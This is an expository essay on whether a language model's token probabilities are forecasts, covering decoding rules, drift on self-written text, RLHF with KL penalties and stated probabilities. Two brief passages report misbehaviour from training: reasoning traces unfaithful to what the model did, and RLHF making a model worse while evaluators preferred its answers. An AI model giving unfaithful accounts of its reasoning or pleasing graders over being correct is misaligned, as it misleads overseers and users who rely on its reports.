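Readers have disagreed about how strong a claim the essay makes with its comparison. In a later comment, Oliver Habryka called its core thesis wrong and doubted that a network reaches a low loss by running something like a copy of the writer's mind. Charlie Steiner answered that the essay needs only a smaller claim, that the text itself is the state of the simulated world and the network supplies the rule for changing it. Rohin Shah's rule of thumb for base models was to work out which real process most likely produced the context and expect the model to write what that process would produce next. He added that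 the rule fails in some cases, such as factoring a large number. Habryka replied that the rule is close to a description of the training task.

He also objected that, in Steiner's thinner sense, almost any system that feeds its output back into itself is a simulator. That seems right as far as it goes, since a program that writes "tea" forever also has a rule that leads from one state of the text to the next. Steiner replied that a language model differs because training on predictive loss fits its rule to the way real texts develop. The simulation view needs only this fit to address the question of forecasting, not an account of what happens inside the network.

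### What decoding rules do to the simulation

Most software does not sample directly from the model's distribution, so the text it produces is not a fair run of the simulation. Trauger and Tewari (2025), in *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs*, note that nearly all large language models use temperature scaling, which raises every probability to some power and rescales the results to add up to 1. With a power of 2, the café probabilities become roughly 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. Other rules remove unlikely tokens. Top-p sampling, which Ari Holtzman and colleagues proposed in 2020, keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a chosen total probability. If that total is 0.9, the café model never writes "juice".

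The extreme case is taking the most likely token every time. For the café, this produces a log of 1,000 teas, which is the single most probable log of that length, both for the model and under the true frequencies. Any particular log with some coffees in it is less probable, but there are so many such logs that a real café would almost certainly produce one of them. The chance of it selling 1,000 teas in a row is about 10⁻³⁰¹. Holtzman and colleagues found the same problem in prose, where decoding for the highest probability produced bland, repetitive text unlike what people write.

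Whether this is a fault depends on what the text is for. Trauger and Tewari prove results about two goals, assuming that the model's next-token distributions are exactly right. One goal is to produce each text as often as it occurs in the true distribution, which they associate with creative writing. The other is to give the best single answer, as when someone looks up a fact.

For the first goal, plain sampling is optimal whatever the true distribution is. A rule that always gives the same output has infinite log loss unless only one text is possible. Temperature scaling with any power other than 1 is also suboptimal, unless the true distribution is uniform or only one text is possible. For the second goal, a rule is optimal only if it always outputs a best answer, which rules out plain sampling in nearly every case.

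Taking the most likely token at each step is not always optimal for the second goal either. Suppose the café also sells food. Tea drinkers split evenly between cake and toast, coffee drinkers always have a croissant, and juice drinkers always have a biscuit. The most likely first token is "tea", which leads to "tea, cake" or "tea, toast", each with a probability of 0.25. A rule that looks only one token ahead therefore misses "coffee, croissant", which has a probability of 0.3.

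The best guess also depends on how it is marked. If a pair counts as right only when both items match, the best guess at the next order is "coffee, croissant". If each item earns a separate mark, the best guess is "tea, croissant", because tea is the most popular drink and croissants are the most popular food. No customer ever orders that pair, so a perfectly informed guesser would write something that a good simulation would never contain.

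Trauger and Tewari define a family of losses that includes both ways of marking and prove that no fast decoding rule is optimal for all distributions. A rule that can only look up next-token probabilities may have to check practically every possible text to rule out a better one, and the number of texts grows exponentially with length. Looking further ahead helps in some cases and hurts in others. In simulations with short sequences and up to eight possible symbols, lookahead rules missed the best answer about 10 per cent of the time when each symbol was marked separately, even for distributions that strongly favoured a few symbols.

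Adjusting a model can still help if it is wrong to begin with. Raising the café model's probabilities to the power 0.6 flattens them to about 0.56, 0.26 and 0.17, and cuts the average loss on real orders from 1.122 to 1.037 nats. The adjusted sampler therefore simulates the café better than plain sampling. Whether a decoding rule improves or worsens a simulation depends on which errors the model makes, and those errors can change as the model writes.

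### When the context is the model's own writing

In ordinary pre-training, every context comes from a real text, but in use the context fills up with tokens that the software sampled. *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (Huszár, 2015) describes the consequences for the recurrent networks of the time. Sampling occasionally produces an unlikely token, which gives the model a context unlike anything in its training data. The model typically has trouble recovering, and its output ends up looking like random symbols.

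This is a more serious problem for the simulation reply than the missing next token. The model's record as a forecaster comes from contexts that people wrote. A thousand tokens into its own response, the model may be forecasting the continuation of a text unlike any in that record, as if the insurer were estimating the cost of rebuilding a kind of house it had never insured.

Researchers can measure the drift by comparing the model's average loss on its own text with its loss on human text. The loss on its own text is uninformative alone, but the gap between the two can reveal a fault. The café model's loss is 0.802 on its own text and 1.122 on human text, so it is too sure of itself. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) found the opposite gap for GPT-2. Its perplexity was 23.7 on human text and 61.2 on its own long generations,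 so it became much more uncertain as it wrote. The paper also showed that, in the worst case, even a very small average error per token puts almost no limit on how the entropy of a long generated text behaves.

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, checked whether larger models still have the problem. They call a model entropy calibrated if the two numbers match. Matching is a weak test of quality, since the forecaster that gives each drink a probability of one third passes it. They had base models from four families, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters, continue the openings of Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens.

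The loss stayed level or fell slightly over the course of human text, but the entropy kept rising over the course of the models' own text. For articles and stories, it rose about as fast in large models as in small ones. For programming, it rose moderately more slowly as models grew.

Cao and colleagues suggest that rare tokens derail the model. In their simplified theory, this happens when it generates a token that it saw only once in training. More training data makes any given token more familiar but also brings in new rare ones, so how quickly the risk falls depends on how common rare tokens are. In prose they are very common, and for the stories the theory predicts that cutting the error tenfold would take about 10¹⁰ times as much data. The measured trends were fairly close to the predictions, but the agreement could be partly luck because there were only three collections of text. Cao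 and colleagues call for tests on more.

Everyday users don't see chatbots drift into noise because engineers have ways of suppressing the drift. Decoding rules such as top-p sampling remove the unlikely tokens that start it. Instruction tuning, a form of post-training, also lowers the entropy, and Cao and colleagues found that the entropy of the largest models was too low after tuning. Both remedies allow longer, more coherent answers, but they increase the loss on human text, which means the model forecasts that text less well. This tradeoff may be avoidable. Cao and colleagues prove that a model could lose its excess entropy without any increase in loss if a second model could accurately predict the future entropy of a text, but their procedure is too slow to use in practice.

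### Training on self-written context

An apparently simpler solution is to include some of the model's own writing in the context during training. Bengio and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2015, called scheduled sampling. At each token of a real text, the training program randomly either keeps the real token in the context or replaces it with one sampled from the model. It always scores the model on the real next token. Replacements are rare at first and become more common as training proceeds. The method contributed to the winning entry in an image-captioning contest that year.

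Huszár showed that the objective is improper, meaning that a model can score better by reporting something other than the true distribution. His proof uses texts of two symbols. We can illustrate them with the café's orders of a drink and a food. Suppose a customer ordered tea and cake. The program replaces "tea" with a sampled "coffee", then scores the model on how much probability it gives to "cake". The customer's choice of cake had nothing to do with the sampled coffee. When the drink has been replaced, the model therefore scores best by ignoring it and reporting how often the café sells each food overall.

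If the program replaces half the drinks, and the model gets the drink probabilities right, the model's best report after "coffee" gives a croissant a probability of 0.65, although coffee drinkers in the real café always have one. As the share of replacements approaches 100 per cent, the best report comes to depend only on the position in the text, not on the context. A model that reported this way would recover easily from its mistakes, because they would not affect its later reports.

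The contest result needs another explanation. Huszár guessed that the training had stopped well before reaching the objective's best solution and happened to land on something useful. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) reports another weakness that researchers found in 2017: the method's training signal could not distinguish an isolated error from one that sets off further errors.

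Huszár's own diagnosis was that maximum likelihood is the wrong objective for a model whose only purpose is to generate realistic samples. Pre-training penalises a model for giving too little probability to things that people write. A reader of generated text objects to something else, namely things that nobody would write. Swapping the two distributions in the divergence gives a penalty for that:

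$$\sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

Suppose one café model gives 0.1 to milk, which the café doesn't sell, and divides the rest among the three drinks in the true proportions. Its divergence in the usual direction is only 0.105 nats, so it is a decent forecaster, but its divergence in the swapped direction is infinite because it sometimes writes orders for milk. The model that is certain of tea is a hopeless forecaster, with an infinite divergence in the usual direction, but its divergence in the swapped direction is only 0.693 nats because every order it writes is plausible.

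Both directions of the divergence reach zero only when the model matches the true distribution exactly, so a perfect forecaster would also be a perfect simulator. Imperfect models have to trade one kind of error for the other. Huszár did not think engineers could train on the swapped divergence directly. It requires the probability $q_i$ that real writers would have produced the text the model has just written, and we have only a finite sample of what they did write.

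## The case that a token becomes a choice after reinforcement learning

A model's own samples cannot show whether its probabilities are accurate, but someone else can still grade the text. Reinforcement learning uses such grades, one for each whole response. Several writers conclude that after this training a token is a move the model makes because similar moves have led to reward, and no longer a guess about how some text continues.

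In *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, McGoldrick (2026) calls the usual description incomplete rather than wrong. He thinks it fair to say that a base model behaves as a next-token predictor. An assistant still looks like one because it produces one token at a time, but it learned partly from text that it generated itself while exploring.

### Two chess programs

McGoldrick imagines two chess programs. The first trains on a large database of grandmaster games and predicts the move a grandmaster would most likely play in a new position. The second picks the move that gives it the best chance of winning, and it learns partly from games it generated itself. Both take in a position and return a move. Downes (2026), who found the argument convincing, quotes McGoldrick as saying that calling the second program a next-move predictor "would be strange".

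*Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* describes a program that learned from people's games on Lichess and aims for human-like moves instead of the best ones. It matches the human move up to 53 per cent of the time, compared with about 43 per cent for versions of Leela, a similar program that learned by playing against itself, and about 38 per cent for Stockfish, another strong engine.

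Suppose seven in ten players overlook a threat in some position and grab a pawn. Maia, which predicts human moves, should then give taking the pawn a probability of 0.7. A program meant to win would blunder seven times out of ten in that position if it chose its moves with the same probabilities.

The program in this example also makes forecasts, because it needs to estimate each move's chance of winning in order to pick the best one. Anyone can check those estimates against the results of games. The probability that the program plays a given move is a different number. In a hopeless position, it might play one move 95 per cent of the time because every alternative loses faster, even though that move has almost no chance of winning.

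A common reply to McGoldrick is that an assistant still predicts, but now it predicts which token will lead to a successful answer. A model might well compute something like that internally, but its next-token probabilities don't measure each token's chance of success, just as the 95 per cent doesn't measure the chance of winning the game.

A language model can also be trained first on right answers and then on rewards. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data in Sequential Domains*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2025) trained a model to predict the best move directly, then used reinforcement learning. This led to stronger play than the other preparations they tried, but the reinforcement learning also produced written reasoning that was unfaithful to what the model did. Training on right answers can therefore make the later training on rewards work, so it is hard to say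 when such a model stopped predicting moves and started choosing them.

### How a grade changes the probabilities

For qualities such as helpfulness, the grade ultimately comes from people. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and people rank them. Since nobody can rank every response in a long training run, engineers use the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a number $r(x, y)$. Dalvi gives its loss for a pair in which people preferred response $y_w$ to response $y_l$:

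$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between two rewards into a probability that people will prefer the first response. If the first response's reward is higher by 2, the probability is 0.88. The loss is 0.13 nats if people prefer that response and 2.13 nats if they prefer the other.

The reward model's training also uses the log score, which is strictly proper. The model assigns a probability to a person's choice, the person chooses without seeing that probability, and the score compares the two. So the forecaster in this kind of training is the reward model, and it forecasts people's preferences.

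Other tasks have answers that a program can check, so engineers don't need a reward model. Training a model with these checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. According to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the team that coined the name, which included Lambert, first planned to call it reinforcement learning with *ground truth* rewards. The book says that verifiable and ground truth rewards are subtly different. A mathematics problem may have a single true answer, whereas a set of tests for a computer program accepts any program that passes.

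The next step is the same for both kinds of reward. Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model, now treated as a policy, writes response $y$ to prompt $x$. The simplest method changes the model's settings in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\, r(x, y) \sum_t \nabla \ln \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \Big].$$

Here $\nabla \ln \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the change in settings that most rapidly raises the log probability of token $y_t$ after the tokens before it. Pre-training uses this expression for the next token in an existing text, while reinforcement learning uses it for tokens that the model has just written and multiplies it by the reward. McGoldrick makes the comparison in two short code sketches that share a function called "make_more_likely". The pre-training sketch gives the function the actual next token, and the reinforcement learning sketch gives it an explored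 token and the reward.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two of them reach the right answer, for a reward of 1 each. Training programs commonly subtract the average reward, here 0.25, so each token in a successful attempt gets a weight of +0.75, which raises its probability, and each token in a failed attempt gets −0.25, which lowers it. If all eight attempts begin with "Let", that token's total weight is 2 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 = 0. If both successful attempts contain the same pointless detour and the failed ones don't, the program makes the detour more likely too. Over many attempts, useful tokens tend to become more likely because they appear more often in successes, even though the program never looks up which token should have come next.

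Some of the behaviour this training produces did not appear in anyone's example answers. Karpathy, in the passage that Willison quotes, says that models trained on checkable rewards spontaneously develop strategies such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations and going back and forth between approaches. The programmer antirez gives the example of making a program run faster, where a model could in theory keep improving for a very long time because the reward is so clear. If the model wrote a program faster than any written by people, there would be no existing text for that program to match.

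Boris the Brave considers reinforcement learning the most important reason to stop calling language models predictors. After that training, he writes, the model is no longer trying to predict any specific token in any meaningful sense, and it makes choices that lead to good outcomes overall. He compares writing to driving, where every journey consists of single turns taken one after another, but the turns are only the part that a bystander can see.

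His driver is a spy who wants to blend in with the traffic, and who resembles a base model more than an assistant. The spy should turn left about as often as other drivers would in the same place, whereas a commuter should turn left if that is the way to work, even if no one else ever does.

A reader replied under the post that people who say "next-token predictor" haven't forgotten about reinforcement learning, but mean that many of the models' weaknesses, such as skills that depend heavily on the available training data, come from the large part that prediction plays in building them. That may be true, and Boris objects only to the limits that people infer from the term. But the reply is about where a model's abilities come from, which doesn't settle whether its tokens are choices. A former weather forecaster who decides to take an umbrella is making a decision, even if she learned everything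 she knows about clouds in her old job.

The policy's choices also depend on a grader who can be wrong. Dalvi cites an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which training on human feedback made a model worse at question answering and programming, even though evaluators liked its responses better.

### Why a reward is not a proper score

Someone who holds that every distribution is a forecast could answer that a reward is just another way of scoring one. The trouble is the shape of the score. A policy's expected reward is

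$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x, y),$$

in which each probability is simply multiplied by a fixed number. This is a weighted average of the rewards, and an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. The policy therefore earns the most by putting all its probability on the response with the highest reward. If several responses tie for the highest, any division of the probability among them earns the same.

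Suppose a trainer gives the café model one point whenever its sampled drink matches the next customer's order. On average, this gives the same reward as the rule that encouraged a forecaster to exaggerate by paying her £1 times the probability she gave to what happened. Sampling from the true frequencies again averages 0.38 points per customer, while the café model averages 0.35 + 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.43.

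| Policy for tea, coffee, juice | Average reward | Average log cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| True frequencies: 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.38 | 1.030 |
| The model: 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.43 | 1.122 |
| Certain of tea: 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | infinite |

The reward ranks the three in exactly the opposite order to the log score, even though the trainer never looks at the model's probabilities.

The drift appears even in a simplified version of this training, in which the model guesses many customers' orders and the trainer keeps only the correct guesses, then retrains the model on them with the log score. A drink's share of the correct guesses is proportional to how often the model says it times how often customers order it. A model that starts from the exact true frequencies moves to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11 after one round, close to the overconfident model in the table. The overconfident model itself would move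 to 0.81, 0.14 and 0.05 after one round and to 0.93, 0.06 and 0.01 after three. Each round is ordinary next-token training on a fixed set of texts, but those texts are a biased selection from the model's own guesses, and the bias compounds with each round.

The conflict disappears when only one response is acceptable. If someone asks for seven times eight and the model may reply with a bare number, both the reward and the log score are highest when it gives "56" a probability of 1. They come apart when outcomes vary, as they do in the café, or when many different responses would do, as with most requests for an essay. (A trainer can also have the model state a probability and build the reward from a proper score, which is a separate method with its own problems.)

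### What the penalty changes

So far the policy has been free to go wherever the reward is highest. The recipe for learning from human preferences that Dalvi describes holds it back. Leaving out the prompt $x$ to keep the notation short, and writing $\pi_0$ for the model as it was just before reinforcement learning began, the training program maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} \right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{pre-training text}}\left[\ln \pi(z)\right].$$

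The first part is the reward. The second is a penalty for giving responses much more probability than the starting model did, and the engineers set its strength, $\beta$. The third is ordinary pre-training, weighted by $\gamma$. Dalvi counts only the third part as direct training in next-token prediction, but grants that the penalty is arguably an indirect form of it, because it keeps the policy near a model that learned by predicting.

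The penalty has a larger effect than that description suggests. Take $\gamma = 0$ and define a new distribution by multiplying each response's starting probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescaling:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Solving this for $r(y)$ and putting the result into the objective gives

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} \;=\; \beta \ln Z - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}.$$

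The policy cannot affect $\beta \ln Z$. The sum on the right is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the objective has a single best policy, $\pi^*$, which gives nonzero probability to every response that the starting model could have written.

The policy is the first argument of the divergence, so this is the swapped divergence that Huszár thought engineers could not train on directly. They can train on it here because the target depends only on the starting model's probabilities and the reward, and the program can calculate both.

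Suppose the starting model matches the café's true frequencies of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a trainer who wants to read about coffee gives a reward of 1 for "coffee" and 0 for the other drinks. With $\beta = 0.5$, coffee's probability of 0.3 is multiplied by $e^2$, or about 7.39, which gives 2.217, while the other two values stay at 0.5 and 0.2. Dividing each value by their sum, 2.917, gives new probabilities of 0.17, 0.76 and 0.07.

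| Policy for tea, coffee, juice | Reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged: 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Reweighted: 0.17, 0.76, 0.07 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Always coffee: 0, 1, 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Always writing "coffee" earns the full reward, but the penalty for it is large enough to make the mixed policy better.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL Penalties is Better Viewed as Bayesian Inference* that this formula has the form of Bayes' rule, which revises probabilities in light of evidence. The starting model supplies the prior, and the factor $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ acts as the evidence. They argue that reward alone is a flawed objective for language models because it collapses the distribution onto a few responses. With the penalty, the task becomes approximating a target distribution, and they think reinforcement learning is the wrong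 framework for describing it.

A forecaster at the café could arrive at the same numbers. Suppose she knows the true frequencies and then sees the barista reach for a certain jug, which happens 7.39 times as often before a coffee as before a tea or a juice. She should forecast 0.17, 0.76 and 0.07. If her probabilities match the trained model's and come from the same arithmetic, it seems arbitrary to call hers a forecast and the model's a choice.

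### What remains of the forecast

The reweighted model still preserves the relative probabilities of responses with equal rewards. Tea, for example, is still two and a half times as likely as juice because the two drinks earn the same reward. There is also one best distribution, so we can measure how far a trained model is from it, which we couldn't do for a model scored on its own samples.

It is less obvious what the new distribution forecasts. Unlike the jug, the trainer's liking for coffee is not evidence about the next order, and customers will still order tea half the time. On their orders, the reweighted model's average log loss is 1.500 nats, up from 1.030 before the training. If the new distribution is a forecast, it must be a conditional one, of how a text would continue given that graders would approve of it.

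For some rewards that description is exactly right. Let $r(y)$ be the logarithm of the probability that a reader would call response $y$ polite, and set $\beta$ to 1. Then $e^{r(y)}$ is that probability, and $\pi^*$ is the starting model's distribution over responses given that a reader would call the response polite. We could test this forecast by collecting texts that readers had called polite.

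Most rewards are not logarithms of probabilities, however, and engineers set $\beta$ by trial and error. Halving $\beta$ in the café from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the probability of coffee from 0.76 to 0.96, as if the forecaster had seen two independent jugs instead of one, but the engineer has only decided that the reward should count for more. Korbak and colleagues are right about the mathematics for any value of $\beta$. Whether the result is a forecast seems to depend on whether the reward represents evidence, and a mere preference for coffee does not.

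As $\beta$ shrinks, the starting model matters less. At $\beta = 0.1$, coffee has a probability above 0.999. Suppose instead that the starting model gave a response one chance in a million, and that this response alone earns a reward of 1. With $\beta = 0.05$, its new probability is 0.998. One can still call this an update of the old forecast, although little of that forecast remains.

The best policy as $\beta$ approaches zero depends on the kind of reward. A reward model gives nearly every response a slightly different score, so the best policy settles on the single response with the highest one. If the reward is instead a pass-or-fail check that accepts coffee or juice but not tea, the best policy approaches 0.6 for coffee and 0.4 for juice. These are the starting forecast's probabilities with tea ruled out, so they are still a good conditional forecast.

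Without the penalty, this guarantee no longer holds. Coffee every time, juice every time and any mixture of the two then earn the same reward, so the objective no longer favours the original proportions. Some recent methods omit the penalty. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) leaves it out of a recipe for training models to reason at length, on the ground that such a model has to move far from its starting point anyway. Even then, much of the old distribution usually survives, because a real training run is finite and starts from the original model, but the Bayesian formula can no longer be used to calculate how much.

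### Lost variety

If reinforcement learning turns a predictor into something else, the result should be worse at predicting. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared base models with models trained on human preferences and found that the preference-trained models were worse at next-token prediction on ordinary documents, although they are much better at following instructions and writing long answers.

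Li and colleagues suggest that there is a trade-off between the two abilities. To stay coherent over a long answer, the trained models restrict their own randomness. When one of them answers the same prompt many times, certain stretches of wording recur across the answers, and the rest of the text fits around them. Li and colleagues call these stretches anchor spans and compare them to a blueprint, though whether the network plans its text in advance is a separate question. Because the models put so much probability on the anchor spans, they assign little to documents that lack them, as most human-written documents do.

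This is good evidence that an assistant's distribution forecasts ordinary text poorly. The distribution could still be a conditional forecast of text that gets high grades, because such a forecast should also do badly on text in general, as the coffee-favouring model did on real orders.

Variety among equally good answers is a better test, because under the reweighting formula their proportions should not change. Ordinary training can change them. In a simple version, the program keeps one adjustable number for each drink and turns the numbers into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling. Suppose it again accepts coffee or juice, with no penalty, and the starting probabilities are 0.5 for tea, 0.3 for coffee and 0.2 for juice. The model writes "coffee" more often than "juice", so the program reinforces it more often, and one full-sized step raises coffee's number by 0.15 and juice's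 by 0.10. Coffee is then 1.58 times as likely as juice, up from 1.50, though both earn the same reward. The ratio keeps growing until tea has almost vanished.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for a loss of this kind in models trained on checkable answers. They let models attempt each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with many attempts.

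For example, suppose a base model solves each of two problems in one attempt out of ten. After training, it solves the first in nine attempts out of ten and never solves the second. Its average success rate per attempt has risen from 10 to 45 per cent. But given 50 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only the first.

The Bayesian formula rules this out for problems on which the model has trained fully. With a pass-or-fail reward, it never lowers the probability of a correct response, so the chance of solving a problem could not fall for any number of attempts. Yue and colleagues' result therefore suggests that real training does not produce the reweighted distribution. The comparison is loose, though, because test problems may not resemble training problems, and the formula doesn't cover how learning transfers from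 one to the other.

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) obtained a more favourable result in *ProRL*. They trained for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. They kept the penalty for moving away from the starting model, but periodically replaced that model with a more recent copy of the policy. Their trained model beat its base model across a wide range of attempt counts, and solved some problems that the base model failed however many attempts it had. Replacing the starting model weakens the case for calling the policy's output a forecast, because each replacement lets the policy move further from the model that learned to predict human text.

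## The case that only a stated probability is a forecast about the world

The probability a model assigns to a token is about text, whether or not the model was trained with reinforcement learning. A café owner who would rather know what her customers will order can ask the model how likely the next one is to choose tea. The percentage the model writes is a forecast, because it doesn't affect the customer's order and the owner can score it afterwards.

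Wagner and Abend argue that people who want the probability of an event should ask the model to state it rather than use its token probabilities. In the version for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, labelled a position paper, they call this "the only theoretically sound method".

### Three tasks and a biased coin

The argument starts from three tasks that people set language models. In distribution estimation, which is the task in pre-training, the model should give each continuation of a text the probability with which people write it. In response prediction, the model should give the single best answer. In target distribution estimation, it should give the probabilities of events in the world, even though it has learned from text, a biased sample of reports about those events.

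Wagner and Abend illustrate the difference with a coin that lands heads more often than tails. To put numbers on it, suppose the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, but in people's writing about coins the result is heads 80 per cent of the time.

| What the user wants | Best response | How often the response is "heads" |
|---|---|---|
| A continuation of "The coin landed on" | "heads" or "tails", as often as people write each | 80% |
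| A guess at the next toss | "heads" every time | 100% |
| The chance of heads | "60 per cent" every time | never |

The coin's true bias appears only in the wording of the last response, never as the probability of the token "heads". As with the café's drinks, varying the guesses to match the true odds, by guessing heads 60 per cent of the time, would only lower the share of correct guesses, in this case from 60 per cent to 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 per cent. If the coin favoured tails, the best guess would switch to tails, but the continuation would still lean towards heads because people's writing would be the same.

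Real models do lean towards heads. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, asked GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model to flip a coin, five times with a plain request and five times with the word "fair" added. Both models answered "heads" every time, with an average token probability of at least 0.998. Both also answered "four" every time they were asked to roll a die. This would be harmless if the user wanted a guess, but someone who asks for a coin flip wants a random result. For such requests, Wagner and Abend suggest having the model write out the odds. Ordinary software could then use them to pick a result at random.

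### When token probabilities would match events

Wagner and Abend ask when a token probability could also be the probability of an event. They imagine the text as the work of a writer with beliefs about the world and aims in writing, and they consider three cases.

In one, the writer can report the same event in several wordings, such as "Heads" and "The coin landed on heads". The probability of either string then depends partly on people's taste in phrasing. To get a probability for the event, one has to add up the probabilities of all the strings $w$ that report it:

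$$p(\text{event} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{w \text{ reports the event}} p(w \mid \text{prompt}).$$

Even this sum only measures how often people report heads, which may not be how often coins land that way.

In another case, the writer has seen the outcome. If writers always report what they see, the share of "heads" in the text equals the share of heads among the tosses. The café's log is like this, since every entry accurately records an order. In most text, though, the shares can differ, because writers lie, misperceive things and leave out what seems obvious. Wagner and Abend cite a 2021 study by Paik and colleagues, in which language models were biased towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

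In the remaining case, the writer has not seen the outcome and has to guess. Writers may guess in different ways, and the text reflects a mixture of them. Suppose every writer knows that the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Half of them always name the likelier side, and the other half say "heads" 60 per cent of the time. The share of "heads" in their text is

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.8.$$

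A model that matched this text perfectly would give "heads" a probability of 0.8, although every writer knew the true probability was 0.6. The token probability would also be 0.6 if two conditions held together, which Wagner and Abend call correct belief and faithful reporting. Correct belief means that the writer's estimate matches the true probability, and faithful reporting means that the writer guesses each side in proportion to that estimate. Without these conditions, the figures could agree only by coincidence. Faithful reporting is an odd habit for somebody who wants to guess correctly, because always naming the likelier side succeeds more often.

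Asking for the probability itself removes this conflict, because a writer who wants to be accurate does best by stating the odds she believes. The stated probability can still be no better than her belief.

### Keys, birthdays and a flat Earth

Wagner and Abend think that many published criticisms of language models come from confusing these tasks. For example, suppose people continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" nine times as often as with "is". A model that continues the sentence should give "are" nine times the probability of "is". But if someone quotes the words and asks which word is most likely to follow, the best answer is always "are".

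Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared these two ways of testing a model's grammar and found that the answers to questions were worse than the direct token probabilities. Wagner and Abend reply that the two distributions should differ, so a gap between them is not a defect. They make the same criticism of a 2024 paper of their own, which instructed models to fill in a missing word and used the results in place of text probabilities.

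The reply explains why an answer should be more concentrated than a continuation, but not why the answer should be worse. A model that favours "are" in a sentence but "is" when asked about that sentence has made a mistake on either view. Hu and Levy are also still right to warn that a model's wrong answers to questions about grammar do not prove that it lacks the grammar.

The next example is a question about when Mark Bils was born. One model gives a date flatly, and another gives the same date but adds that it isn't sure. Suppose the date has a 30 per cent chance of being right and no other date has more than 2 per cent. A model giving its best single answer should choose this date every time, so the date's generation probability should be close to 1. The chance that it is correct is still 30 per cent, and only the hedge conveys this uncertainty. Yona and colleagues (2024) measured a model's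 confidence by its generation probability, so they would count the hedge as unnecessary. On Wagner and Abend's account, the model should include it.

Many studies of calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, report that assistants are overconfident because they give high token probabilities to answers that are often wrong. Wagner and Abend call this a category error, since a model that aims for the best single answer should put nearly all its probability on its best guess, however doubtful the guess is. They also count these high probabilities as evidence for their account, but the evidence is weak because a model that merely overestimated its own knowledge would produce them too.

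Wagner and Abend's last example uses figures based on a 2022 survey of American adults, in which 80 per cent say the Earth is round, 10 per cent say it is flat and 10 per cent are unsure. A model that sampled its answers in these proportions would confidently tell one user in ten that the Earth is flat. Wagner and Abend prefer a model that gives everyone the same answer, covering the majority view, the scientific evidence and the existence of a minority who disagree.

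Sampling shows each user only one view from the range of opinion. It also treats the share of people who believe something as the probability that it is true, and that share can be too low or too high. If 101 judges each have a 60 per cent chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, about 60 per cent of them will usually give the right answer, but the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. The majority need not be so reliable if the judges have all read the same mistaken book, because their errors are then no longer independent.

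### Shannon's guessing game

In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published the results of a game in which a player sees part of a text and keeps guessing the next letter until the guess is right. Shannon used the number of guesses to calculate upper and lower bounds on the entropy of English. The game looks like an early version of what language models do, and some researchers have treated it as one.

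Wagner and Abend object that the player never gives a probability. A player who knew the café's true frequencies would guess tea, then coffee, then juice, and so would a player who used the overconfident model's 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Both would need one guess for half the customers, two for 30 per cent and three for 20 per cent, although their forecasts would get different log scores. The game also requires a sensible order for all the guesses, and training a model only to give the best single answer does not reward it for ranking the second-best answer second.

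### What answer probabilities are good for

Many researchers nevertheless read the probability of an answer as the model's confidence in it, and get useful results. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that larger models were well calibrated on a range of multiple-choice questions. They also had a 52-billion-parameter model answer questions and then judge whether each answer was true. Its answers in trivia, arithmetic and programming were more accurate when it gave the token "True" a probability above 0.5 than they were overall.

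Wagner and Abend list this paper among those that mistake output probabilities for confidence. But this kind of filter works as long as right answers tend to get higher probabilities than wrong ones, just as a thermometer with the wrong scale can still show which of two rooms is warmer.

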